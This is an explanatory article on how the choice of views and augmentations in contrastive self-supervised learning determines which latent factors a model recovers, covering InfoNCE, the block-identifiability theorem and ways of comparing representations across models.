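# How the choice of views and augmentations decides which latent factors self-supervised models share

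## What are views, and why might they decide what a model learns?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on data without human-provided labels, such as "cat" for a picture of a cat. Engineers build the training task from the data itself. Language models, for instance, learn by predicting a missing or upcoming piece of text. In computer vision, a common approach is to take two observations that belong together, such as two altered copies of one photograph, and train the network to give both nearly the same output. Researchers call the two observations views, and the pair a positive pair. The network has to ignore whatever differs between the views, so the choice of pairs may decide which aspects of the world it represents, though researchers disagree about how far this is true.

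A photograph and its caption are two views of one scene, and so are two frames of a video. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, describe sensors that track a speaker's tongue and lip movements while a microphone records the sound. Both recordings depend on the speech sound and on who is talking, but room acoustics affect only the microphone recording. Variation like this, private to one view, is nuisance.

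A still photograph doesn't come with a second view, so engineers make a pair by randomly altering the picture twice. Each alteration is called an augmentation. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely copied recipe, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It cuts out a random patch and resizes it, distorts the colours, and blurs the result. The pairing scheme is the whole rule, designed or natural, that decides which observations form positive pairs and how often. Designing one takes human judgement, because people pick augmentations that should preserve a picture's meaning. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) remark in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* that this is arguably a weak form of supervision.

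### Latent factors and a running example

Theories of what such training recovers start from an imaginary renderer that produces each picture from a set of inputs. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a red car, for which the inputs are "car" as the object, "red" as the colour and some values for the position. These inputs are latent factors, which are variables that help generate an observation but do not appear in it directly. The model is $x = f(z)$, where $z$ is the full list of factors, $x$ is the picture and $f$ is the renderer, also called the mixing function. The list may hold a handful of numbers while the picture holds hundreds of thousands. An encoder $g$ is the trained function that maps a picture to a vector of numbers, called its representation.

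Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that $f$ is smooth and invertible, so no two settings of the factors give the same picture. This fails when one object hides another. The assumption lets them describe an augmentation by its effect on the factors, even though in practice it acts on pixels. They treat the altered picture as the one $f$ would have produced from a slightly different $z$. Content is the set of factors that the pairing scheme never changes within a pair, and style is the set that it can change. A style factor need not change every time, as when a colour distortion leaves position unchanged or a horizontal flip leaves the colours unchanged.

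In a hypothetical example, two encoders with the same architecture train on the same pictures. Each picture shows one object, and the pictures differ in four latent factors: the object's shape, its hue, its position in the frame, and the lighting. Model A trains on positive pairs made by changing colours, and Model B on pairs made by cropping.

| Latent factor | Within model A's pairs (colour changes) | Within model B's pairs (crops) |
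|---|---|---|
| Shape | same | same |
| Hue | varies | same |
| Position | same | varies |
| Lighting | varies | same |

This is a simplification. A real crop also changes the object's apparent size and may cut off part of it, and a colour change only roughly imitates a change of lighting. In the simplified version, shape is the only factor that counts as content for both models.

### The two parts of a contrastive loss

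A loss is the number that training minimizes. If it measured only the distance between the encoder's outputs for the two members of each positive pair, the encoder could minimize it perfectly by sending every picture to the same point. This failure is called collapse, and it leaves no information in the representation. Any workable loss therefore needs a second part that keeps the outputs for the whole set of pictures spread out.

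Contrastive losses do this by comparing each true partner with impostors. The standard one is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. Take a batch of $K$ pictures, make two views $x_i$ and $x_i'$ of each, and scale every representation to length one. In its usual form for augmented images the loss is

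$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\big(g(x_i)\cdot g(x_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j')/\tau\big)}\right]$$

The dot product measures how similar two representations are, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right partner out of $K$ candidates. With 256 candidates, a collapsed encoder makes them all equally similar, so its loss is log 256, about 5.5, the same as for random guessing. An encoder that gives partners a similarity of 1 and everything else a similarity of 0 has a loss of about 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1.

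Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The alignment term comes from the numerator and pulls partners together, while the term from the denominator pushes different pictures apart. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) analyzes the loss as the number of impostors grows without limit. In that limit, the alignment term is smallest exactly when partners coincide, and the other term is smallest when the representations cover the unit sphere evenly, provided some encoder can achieve this. On a finite dataset, no encoder can do both at once, because perfect alignment maps all the augmented copies of a picture to a single point and a finite number of points cannot cover a sphere, so training ends in a compromise.

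Other methods avoid collapse without negative examples. BYOL compares the encoder's output with that of a slowly updated copy, SimSiam blocks the training signal along one of its two branches, and Barlow Twins pushes the coordinates of the representation to be uncorrelated. All three still train the encoder to give similar representations to two views of the same input.

This pull and push makes the pairs look decisive. If model A's representation depended on hue, the two members of a pair would land in different places and the alignment term would rise. If it dropped shape, cubes and spheres would land in the same places and the representations would be less spread out. Training therefore pushes A to lose hue and keep shape.

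Van den Oord and colleagues make the same point more exactly. They show that the best possible score for two observations is proportional to the positive-pair kernel, which is how often the two occur as a pair divided by how often they would do so by chance. For a red cube on the left and a blue cube on the left, this ratio can be large under A's scheme but is zero under B's, because no crop turns red into blue. For a red cube on the left and a red cube on the right, the reverse holds. The ratio depends only on the pictures and the pairing scheme, not on the network.

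Van den Oord and colleagues also interpret their loss as a way to maximise mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one view from the other. Later evidence weakens that interpretation. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, built a corrected loss that estimates mutual information accurately, but found that it did not improve performance on later tasks. They attribute the success of contrastive learning to the ratio itself.

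However, a model may not learn every factor its pairs share, because the loss rewards telling pictures apart and some of those factors may be enough to do that. Chen and colleagues noticed that most crops of one photograph have similar colours, and that a histogram of the colours is enough to tell photographs apart. They suspect that networks trained on crops alone use this shortcut. Model B could similarly match partners by hue and lighting and learn shape badly, even though shape never changes within its pairs.

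### Why unpaired pictures are not enough

Identifiability is the question of whether any method could recover the latent factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable when two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. In their example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The share of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and a deviation of 1 from a mean of 2 and a deviation of 2. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, Reizinger and colleagues point out that red-green-blue and hue-saturation-value coordinates can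 describe the same colour. Identifiability theorems therefore guarantee recovery up to a stated class of such changes of coordinates.

Suppose we have unlimited independently drawn pictures and know that the latent factors behind them are statistically independent. If the mixing is linear, so that every observed number is a weighted sum of the factors, this is nearly enough to recover them. If the mixing is also invertible and none of the factors are Gaussian, we can recover the factors up to their order, scale, sign and a shift. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) collects the proofs. With a general nonlinear mixing, independence is not enough, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 by extending a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For example, suppose we observe people's height and weight, and replace each weight by its percentile among people of the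 same height. The percentile is independent of height by construction, so height and percentile could pass for the two independent factors behind the data. But we could have started with almost any smooth blend of height and weight instead of height, and constructed a second factor independent of that blend in the same way. Each of these pairs reproduces the data perfectly, so we can't use the data to choose between them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the true components, which is absurd.

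The construction works because the observations carry no information about one another. When they do, recovery becomes possible. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that in a time series the true factors must be independent of each other across every time lag as well as at each moment, which gives a false set of factors many more conditions to meet. Pairing pictures can help in the same way, since a false set must then also account for which pictures go together. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use pairs in a way that suits augmentation. They drop the assumption that the factors are independent, but try to recover only the content, as one block.

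### Comparing two representations

To find out whether models A and B have learned the same thing, researchers run both on the same test pictures and measure how closely the relations between pictures in A's representation match those in B's. The degree of match is the models' representational similarity. Researchers compare these relations rather than individual coordinates because the seventh coordinate of A's representation, for example, has no particular connection to the seventh coordinate of B's.

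*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses mutual nearest neighbours to compare models in its experiments. For each test picture, the measure takes the $k$ closest pictures in A's representation and the $k$ closest in B's, then divides the number of pictures on both lists by $k$. The score is the average over all test pictures. If A and B have each kept exactly their own content, the neighbours of a dimly lit red cube on the left are cubes on the left in any colour and light for A, and dimly lit red cubes anywhere in the frame for B. Only pictures that fit both descriptions can appear on both lists. The score runs from 0 to 1, and with 1,001 pictures and $k = 10$, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

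Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models using every pair of test pictures, near or far apart. For each model, it builds a table of the similarities between pictures. It centres both tables to remove any constant offset, then treats them as two long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that rotating a representation or stretching it evenly in all directions doesn't change the result. Because CKA averages over all pairs, two models with similar broad groupings can score well even if they place different pictures close together.

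A third method is to fit a rotation. Each model maps the test pictures to a cloud of points. We rotate one cloud, reflecting it if necessary, to bring it as close as possible to the other, and the remaining distance measures how much the two models differ. A close fit is strong evidence of similarity, because it means that all distances and angles are nearly the same in both clouds. Huh and colleagues cite a case where such a distance-preserving map takes the word embeddings of visual concepts to image embeddings of the same concepts.

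All of these scores depend on the test pictures. If the pictures differed only in shape, models A and B could look identical, but if hue and position also varied, they would look less alike. We also can't tell from a high score which factors produced it.

### The pairing scheme or the world

One position is that the pairing scheme determines what models share. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a block-identifiability theorem, which says that suitable training recovers the content as a whole, up to an invertible function, and discards the style. Models A and B would then share shape, but would differ over hue, position and lighting as long as their pairs differed.

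The other position is that the structure of the world determines what capable models share, whatever pairs, data or objective a designer picks. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind their data, and that larger models and more varied tasks bring them closer to it. If so, a gap like the one between A and B would be a feature of small models with narrow training, and should close as the models grow.

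## What does the block-identifiability theorem prove?

The block-identifiability theorem is the main mathematical support for the view that the pairing scheme determines what models share. Some of its assumptions fail for ordinary augmentations, and it guarantees that the encoder recovers the content only as a block, without determining how the encoder arranges that content.

### The assumptions and the guarantee

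Write the latent factors of a picture as $z = (c, s)$, where $c$ holds the $n_c$ content factors and $s$ holds the $n_s$ style factors. The altered picture has factors $\tilde z = (\tilde c, \tilde s)$. The content-invariance assumption is that

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = \delta(\tilde c - c)\; p(\tilde s \mid s),$$

where $\delta$ puts all the probability on $\tilde c = c$. Content therefore never changes within a pair, not even slightly.

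The style-change assumption is looser. For each pair, a random subset of the style factors changes. Every style factor must have some chance of changing, but it doesn't have to change alone. When a subset changes, its new values must be able to fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old ones, which can be very small. In practice, engineers usually alter both members of a pair, and von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that this helps because the two then differ in more factors. If each alteration changes hue with probability 0.75, two independently altered copies differ in hue about 94% of the time.

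The theorem also requires that the factors vary continuously, that their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere, and that the renderer and its inverse are smooth. We must also know $n_c$, the number of content factors.

Let $\hat c = g(x)$ be the encoder's output for a picture. The encoder block-identifies the content if

$$\hat c = h(c) \quad \text{for some invertible function } h.$$

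The output must not depend on style, and the content must be recoverable from it. For Model A, which trains on colour changes, the content is shape and position. Suppose shape is a continuous quantity such as elongation. An encoder that outputs elongation and position meets the definition, and so does one that outputs their sum and difference. An encoder that outputs only elongation fails because it has lost position. One that outputs elongation and a blend of position and hue fails because its output changes with hue.

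### A case with two variables

The main idea already appears with one content factor $c$, one style factor $s$ and a linear encoder. Suppose both factors have mean zero and variance one, and the encoder outputs $y = ac + bs$. We require $y$ to have variance one, so the encoder can't collapse by setting both weights to zero. Within a pair, $c$ stays the same and $s$ becomes $\tilde s$, so the outputs differ by $b(\tilde s - s)$. The alignment term is

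$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \tilde y)^2\big] = b^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde s - s)^2\big].$$

As long as $s$ sometimes changes, this is zero only if $b = 0$. The variance requirement then forces $a$ to be 1 or −1, so the encoder outputs the content, possibly with its sign flipped.

This holds even if $c$ and $s$ are correlated, because the correlation doesn't appear in the alignment term. But the correlation does affect what we can predict from the output. If it is 0.9, we can predict 81% of the variance in $s$ from $y$, even though the encoder gives $s$ no weight.

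### Three forms of training

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the guarantee for three forms of training, which differ in how they avoid collapse.

One way to recover the content is to fit a generative model with its own renderer and the same assumed split into content and style. If the model reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly, inverting its renderer block-identifies the content. In 2021 the researchers thought this would be hard to apply to images, because generative models did not scale well to them.

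Another option is to train an invertible encoder so that partners have the same first $n_c$ outputs. An invertible encoder can't collapse, since it never sends two different pictures to the same point, so alignment alone is enough to isolate the content in those outputs. But invertibility severely restricts the network's design, and methods such as SimCLR and BYOL do not use invertible encoders.

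The third theorem is closest to practice. It allows any smooth encoder whose $n_c$ outputs lie between 0 and 1, and replaces invertibility with an entropy term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\big] - H\big(g(x)\big).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the outputs spread over the unit cube. InfoNCE approximates this loss when the number of negative samples is large, because its denominator then estimates the entropy. An encoder that isolates content can also minimize the Barlow Twins loss, but encoders that don't isolate content might minimize it too. When the paper appeared, it was an open question whether the mechanisms in BYOL and SimSiam also maximize entropy.

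### Why every minimizer recovers the content

The proof of the third theorem begins by showing that the loss can't go below zero. This holds because the alignment term can't be negative and the entropy of a distribution on the unit cube is at most zero. Only the uniform distribution has an entropy of zero.

Some encoder reaches zero loss. It replaces the first factor of the true content with that factor's percentile, the second factor with its percentile among pictures with the same first factor, and so on. The resulting numbers are uniform on the cube. They depend only on content, so they are identical for both members of a pair, and both terms of the loss are zero. The same construction produced false factors from height and weight, but here it only has to show that zero loss is possible. Any other minimizer must then also reach zero loss, so it gives partners identical outputs and spreads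 its outputs uniformly.

The next step is to show that a minimizer can't depend on style. Suppose its output did change with some style factor, say hue, at some setting of the factors. Because the encoder and the renderer are smooth, at least one coordinate of the output would steadily rise or fall with hue over a short interval around that setting. Two pictures within this interval that differ only in hue would then have different outputs. By continuity, so would all pairs with factors close enough to theirs, and the style-change assumption guarantees that such pairs occur with positive probability. The average distance between partners would then be above zero, which contradicts the perfect score.

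This step also shows why style factors must be free to vary in every direction locally. Suppose colour changes always raised hue and brightness by the same amount. The difference between hue and brightness would never change within a pair, so an encoder could keep that difference without penalty, even though both factors vary.

The last step is to show that the encoder doesn't merge different values of the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a proposition from *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). Under conditions that hold here, a differentiable map is one-to-one if it turns one density that is positive and finite everywhere into another. For example, if there were a single content factor and the encoder folded the line of content values in half, the map would have zero slope at the fold. It would squeeze many content values into a tiny range of outputs,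 making the output density infinite there. This can't happen for a minimizer, because its outputs are uniformly distributed.

This step relies on smoothness. Folding the unit interval at a sharp crease and stretching it back to full length keeps a uniform distribution uniform, but each output then corresponds to two content values. Many networks use piecewise linear units that can produce such creases, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

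### The synthetic experiment

To test the third theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues drew five content and five style variables from normal distributions and mixed them with a randomly chosen invertible network. They trained an encoder with five outputs on pairs of the mixed observations, using InfoNCE with 6,144 candidates. They then fitted a flexible regression to predict the true variables from the encoder's output. The score is $R^2$, the share of variance the regression explains, averaged over three runs.

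| How the researchers generated the data | Content $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent variables, every style variable changes in every pair | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Independent variables, each style variable changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with dependence within the content block and within the style block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, with style also depending on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

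The encoder recovered the content almost perfectly in every case, with no visible problems from its piecewise linear units. Even a linear regression recovered the content with an $R^2$ of 0.98 in the hardest setting, a closer match than the theorem guarantees.

The style score of 0.80 is consistent with the theorem. In that setting, the average value of each style variable is a linear function of the content, so content alone predicts much of the style, as in the two-variable case with a correlation of 0.9. The theorem allows this dependence and rules out only an output that changes when style changes and content stays fixed.

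The score of 0.37 needs a different explanation, because content and style are independent in that setting. The researchers point out that dependent content variables behave like fewer variables. Three outputs were enough to predict the content almost perfectly, and the encoder used its spare outputs for style. This departs from the theorem's ideal case, in which an encoder with five outputs keeps only the five content variables. The content variables also depend on each other in the last setting, so part of the 0.80 may also come from style that the encoder encoded directly. Comparing the 0.80 with how well the true content predicts style would help to show how much.

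### Too few or too many outputs

In experiments, encoders with fewer than five outputs learned a lower-dimensional mixture of the content variables, while those with more than five used the extra outputs to encode style.

The loss explains why extra outputs tend to encode style. Suppose model A has two content factors and three outputs. If all three outputs depended only on content, they would lie on a surface with no volume inside the cube. Their entropy would be minus infinity, so the loss would be infinite. The encoder can avoid this by making its outputs depend partly on style, but then alignment is imperfect.

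This is a problem in practice, because nobody knows the number of content factors in a collection of photographs, and the number changes with the augmentations. For their image experiments on Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered 3D objects, von Kügelgen and colleagues fixed the number of outputs at eight and found their results mostly robust to this choice. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) proves, without requiring the true dimensions, that the learned content depends only on the true content and keeps different values of it distinct. But that result is for data from several domains without matched pairs, so it doesn't remove the requirement to know the number of content factors when the views come from augmentation.

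### Augmentations as counterfactuals

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also give the model a causal interpretation. Content comes from its own hidden causes $u_c$, and style comes from the content together with separate hidden causes $u_s$:

$$c := f_c(u_c), \qquad s := f_s(c, u_s).$$

An augmented picture is then a counterfactual that shows how the original would have looked if something had changed its style and all else had been equal. To compute it, we keep the hidden causes at the values that produced the original, alter the mechanism that produces style, and render the result.

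Hares may have coats that match their surroundings. The kind of animal influences its colour, so shape and hue are correlated across the dataset. Recolouring a photograph of a hare breaks this link for that hare. The paired view then shows the same hare in a coat it would rarely have, rather than another typical hare.

On this interpretation, content can influence style, but not the other way round. If style influenced content, changing the style would also change the content, which has to stay fixed within the pair. For example, a young sunflower turns towards the light, so the direction of the light affects the flower's pose. Relighting a photograph without turning the flower therefore doesn't show what the scene would have looked like under different light.

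### Where the assumptions fail

Real augmentations probably don't leave content exactly unchanged. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *InfoNCE* that crops often keep only a tiny part of a picture. They argue that it is more realistic to assume augmentations change every factor to some degree, and they treat a strict split into content and style as an extreme case.

Style also changes less freely than the theorem requires. Image augmentations tend to change several factors together, so some combination of those factors may stay nearly constant and count as content. Augmentations can also produce images that the dataset's renderer never would. Colour distortion, for example, varies colour in about three dimensions, while the objects in Causal3DIdent vary only in hue. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that an encoder may learn whatever these extra dimensions leave unchanged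 instead of the object's class.

The class of an object is a problem for the theorem because the proof relies on smooth changes and class is discrete. No smooth path of intermediate objects connects a teapot to a hare, for example. The researchers expected that later work could relax the smoothness assumption, which is common in the field.

The theorem also assumes infinite data and an encoder that has reached the global minimum. Real training uses a finite dataset and a finite number of impostors, and it may stop at a worse solution. Finite data can be a serious problem when the network is very flexible. Karakasis and Saad describe an argument about methods that look for agreement between two sets of recordings: flexible enough networks can agree perfectly by sending each training pair to an arbitrary shared point. This solution doesn't show what the recordings have in common. The theorem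 excludes it by assuming that partners agree across the whole distribution, not just on the training examples.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem wouldn't determine which factors should count as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines content and style, and they advise particular care in fields such as medical imaging. If a disease shows up as a slight change in brightness, for instance, augmentations that vary brightness would train the encoder to discard that change. They add that style can be worth keeping when it helps with a later task.

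### Why the guarantee does not fix distances

Since $h$ can be any invertible function, an encoder can block-identify the content and still stretch or bend it, so that pictures with similar content end up far apart in the representation. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, study when contrastive training preserves the distances between all the latent factors, including those that differ within a pair.

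They show that this requires what they call the diversity condition, which means that the pairing scheme can reach every region of latent space that the data occupy from almost any starting picture. Neither model A nor model B meets this condition, because both are trained on pairs that hold some factors fixed. If every partner is possible but closer ones are more likely, how often two pictures are paired indicates how close they are in latent space, and in an idealized setting the encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

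When the pairs hold some factors fixed, the usual loss favours a distorted representation. In Zaliaduonis and colleagues' model, the latent factors are the coordinates of a point on a sphere. Call the fixed coordinates $u$ and the varying ones $v$, and consider the map

$$h_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\lVert (u, \lambda v) \rVert}, \qquad \lambda \text{ slightly below } 1.$$

This map shrinks the varying coordinates and then rescales the result to length one. Partners differ only in $v$, so shrinking it brings them closer together, which lowers the loss. It also makes the outputs less evenly spread, which raises the loss, but by much less when the distortion is small. The distorted map therefore has a lower loss than any map that preserves distances, and a larger network can't fix this because the problem is in the loss itself. This is consistent with block-identifiability, since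 shrinking the varying factors is a step towards discarding style.

The researchers tested this on points from an ordinary sphere, passed through five renderers. With pairs that varied all three coordinates, a standard network recovered the points with a linear $R^2$ of at least 0.99 for every renderer. When the pairs held one coordinate fixed, the score fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the renderers, and to 0.72 for the fifth, with large differences between runs. Because the score measures linear recovery of the whole point, an encoder could keep the fixed coordinate in a curved form and still score badly, so the low scores do not show that the network lost that coordinate.

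Zaliaduonis and colleagues also tried a corrected loss that takes impostors only from points with the same fixed factors as the original. Maps that preserve distances then reach the minimum, but other maps may reach it too. With this loss, the scores for all five renderers were between 0.60 and 0.65. Four of the scores improved, while the fifth fell from 0.72 to 0.62. Encoders built to mirror the renderer's inverse did much better with the ordinary loss, scoring 0.88 or above for the four renderers with a known inverse. This shows that a network's architecture can determine what the pairs alone do not, although these encoders had much of the answer built in.

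A test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers compared a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a fully connected network of similar size. Classification was most accurate with the convolutional network's features and least accurate with the fully connected network's, and this gap grew when the researchers removed cropping from the augmentations. But the true latent factors of these photographs are unknown, so classification accuracy can't directly show whether a network recovered them.

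### Separating the content factors

Block-identifiability also does not separate the individual content factors. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of one encoder that outputs an object's horizontal and vertical position and another that outputs their sum and difference. Both outputs hold the same information, and if both positions stay the same within every pair, the pairs provide no basis for choosing between them.

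Smith's remedy is to let the content vary a little. The researcher gives each picture its own augmentation strengths, records them, and keeps them fixed throughout training. The views of a picture then scatter around a stable average position, and the strengths control how widely each factor scatters. This departs from strict content invariance because the content stays fixed only on average.

Let the two positions vary independently across the views of one picture, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If we scale the sum and the difference so that switching to them is a rotation, their covariance is

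$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2\right).$$

When the variances are equal, the covariance is zero, so the sum and difference look just as independent as the original positions. If a picture with strength $t$ has variances $e^t$ and $e^{2t}$, both are 1 at $t = 0$ and the ambiguity remains. At $t = 1$ they are about 2.7 and 7.4, and the covariance is about −2.3, so an encoder that must keep its coordinates independent for every picture cannot use the sum and difference.

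A factor's variance fingerprint is Smith's term for the rate at which its variance responds to the strengths. The main theorem assumes that the content factors of each picture are independent and normally distributed. If no two factors have the same fingerprint, we can recover each factor separately, up to order, scale and a shift. Factors with the same fingerprint remain mixed in a block.

In a synthetic test with four content factors and a nonlinear renderer, the average correlation between learned coordinates and true factors rose from 0.778 without variation in strength to 0.997 with it. The learner received the strengths but had to infer which factor each one affected. On dSprites, a set of simple 2D shape images, the correlation with horizontal position, vertical position and size rose from 0.837 to 0.932. The whole representation predicted these factors about as well as before, with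 $R^2$ going from 0.88 to 0.85, so the variation mainly changed how the encoder arranged the information. At the largest variation setting, the correlation fell to 0.579 and the $R^2$ to 0.39, but the shifts were also larger on average, so the cause isn't clear.

These experiments used augmentations that Smith designed to target factors known in advance, and did not include natural photographs. The method gives the designer more influence over the representation, because the pairing scheme now affects both which factors count as content and which of those get their own coordinates.

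## When do two separately trained models recover the same factors?

The block-identifiability theorem is about a single model, but we can apply it to two models in turn and compare the results. Suppose models A and B have both reached the optimum of their losses. Let $c_A$ be the factors that stay fixed within A's pairs (shape and position), and $c_B$ those that stay fixed within B's (shape, hue and lighting). For any picture $x$,

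$$g_A(x) = h_A(c_A), \qquad g_B(x) = h_B(c_B),$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are invertible functions. A's representation depends only on $c_A$ and B's only on $c_B$, so what the two have in common depends on how these sets overlap.

### Equal, nested, overlapping and disjoint content

The table compares model A, whose content is shape and position, with four other models.

| Relation to A's content | Other model's content | What we can compute exactly from either representation |
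|---|---|---|
| Equal | shape, position | shape, position |
| Nested | shape | shape |
| Overlapping (model B) | shape, hue, lighting | shape |
| Disjoint | hue, lighting | nothing |

If the content sets are equal, each representation is a function of the other. Call the second model A′. To turn A's output into that of A′, we undo $h_A$ and then apply $h_{A'}$:

$$g_{A'}(x) = h_{A'}\big(h_A^{-1}(g_A(x))\big).$$

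The sets of shared factors are nested if the second model's pairs differ in both colour and position, so that only shape stays fixed. We can compute the second model's output from A's by recovering shape and position and ignoring position. We can't compute A's output from the second model's, because the second model gives the same output wherever the object is.

Models A and B have overlapping sets of factors. Suppose we can compute some quantity from either representation, so that $\varphi(g_A(x)) = \psi(g_B(x))$ for every picture. Moving the object and changing nothing else leaves B's output the same, so the quantity can't depend on position. Changing only the hue or lighting leaves A's output the same, so the quantity can't depend on those either, and it can depend only on shape. This argument needs every combination of factors to be possible, which the theorem assumes. If every cube were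 red and every sphere blue, we could read hue from A's representation by checking the shape.

The sets would be disjoint if the second model's pairs showed different objects in different places, but with the same hue and lighting. By the same argument, the two representations would have only constants in common.

Models with disjoint content can still look alike if their factors are correlated. Karakasis and Saad describe how Gács and Körner asked in 1973 how much two random variables have in common, counting only quantities we can compute from either one alone. This can be much less than their mutual information, and it is zero for most distributions of practical interest. For example, two jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 have about 1.2 bits of mutual information but share no such quantity except a constant. If hue and horizontal position were related in this way, we could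 predict hue well from A's representation.

### Do the augmentations have to agree?

In the idealized setting, two models recover the same block if their pairs hold the same factors fixed, even if different transformations produce those pairs. Model A's pairs come from recolouring a photograph. Model A′ could train on pairs of photographs of the same object in the same place, taken before and after someone repaints it and changes the lamp.

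Von Kügelgen and colleagues provide a partial test with Causal3DIdent. They trained one encoder on small crops with colour distortion, and another on renderings that differed only in the hues of the object, spotlight and background. Both encoders identified the object's class perfectly. Their $R^2$ scores were also similar for the spotlight's position (0.93 and 0.91) and the object's hue (0.30 for both), though less so for the object's rotation (0.56 and 0.30). Colour distortion alone seems closer to changing the hues, but an encoder trained with it gave less similar results, identifying the class only 42% of the time and scoring 0.17 for the spotlight's position. Even similar scores don't prove that two encoders' outputs are functions of each other.

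Two models trained with the same transformations can also differ in which factors are content. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, make three kinds of pairs from colour distortion and rotation. If they choose both settings separately for each view, colour and rotation are both style. If they apply the same colour setting to both views, the altered colour stays fixed within the pair and becomes content. Sharing the rotation setting has the same effect on rotation.

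Two models trained on identical pairs may still recover different factors if their losses differ. Eastwood and colleagues trained SimCLR models on coloured 2D shapes with weak augmentations. With the standard loss, a linear readout predicted the style factors with an $r^2$ of 0.75. When they increased the weight on the alignment term until the two views in each pair had nearly identical representations, this fell to 0.08, while the content score stayed at 1.0. The theorem applies to encoders that align pairs perfectly, and the model trained with the standard loss was well short of that.

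### The same information in different coordinates

Two models can also recover the same factors but score low on representational similarity, because $h_A$ and $h_{A'}$ can be different functions. Suppose both models recover the same two content factors and spread their outputs evenly over a unit square. The second model's outputs could be the first model's outputs with each point rotated about the centre by 50 full turns per unit of distance from the centre, with the rotation falling to zero near the edges. This doesn't bunch the points together, so they still cover the square evenly, and we can undo it exactly. But two points in the same direction from the centre, at distances of 0.20 and 0.21, make 10 and 10.5 turns and end up on opposite sides, so the distance between them grows from 0.01 to 0.41.

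These two models would have a low nearest-neighbour score, and no rotation would align them closely, although a flexible enough regression could predict either model's representation from the other's. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) has the same ambiguity across modalities. Its main theorem recovers the shared factors from each modality up to a separate invertible function, so a single learned coordinate may mix several factors. Separating them requires further assumptions about which factors appear in which pairs of modalities.

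### Combining blocks from several views

An X-ray may show a patient's broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection. Each view depends on only some of the latent factors. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) generalize block-identifiability to any number of such views in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*. They train one encoder for each view in a chosen set and extend the alignment and entropy terms to the whole set. At the optimum, each encoder recovers the block of factors common to all the views in the set.

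Four views have 11 subsets with at least two members, and each could need its own set of encoders. A second theorem uses one encoder per view, along with selectors that pick out the coordinates for each subset. In theory this also removes the need to know how many factors each subset shares, because the training favours selectors that share as many coordinates as possible. The researchers found this hard to optimize, and in practice they set the sizes by hand or tuned them. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) also recovers a block for each subset of modalities, assuming that shared factors may influence modality-specific ones but not the reverse.

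Yao and colleagues then give rules for combining two recovered blocks, which they call identifiability algebra.

| Operation | Factors recovered | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | those in both blocks | none beyond the theorem's |
| Complement | those in the first block only | they are independent of the intersection |
| Union | those in either block | the intersection and the two complements are mutually independent |

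We can find the intersection by treating the two learned representations as new views and applying the theorem again. This also works for separately trained models. If we run A and B on the same pictures and train two new encoders, one on each model's outputs, to agree with each other, the new encoders should recover shape.

Recovering the remaining factors is harder. Suppose we know shape and want to recover position alone from A's representation. If objects of different shapes tend to appear in different places, we could end up with either an object's true position or its offset from the average position for its shape, since either one, together with shape, is enough to reconstruct A's output. It helps if position is independent of shape, because we can then look for a quantity that is independent of shape.

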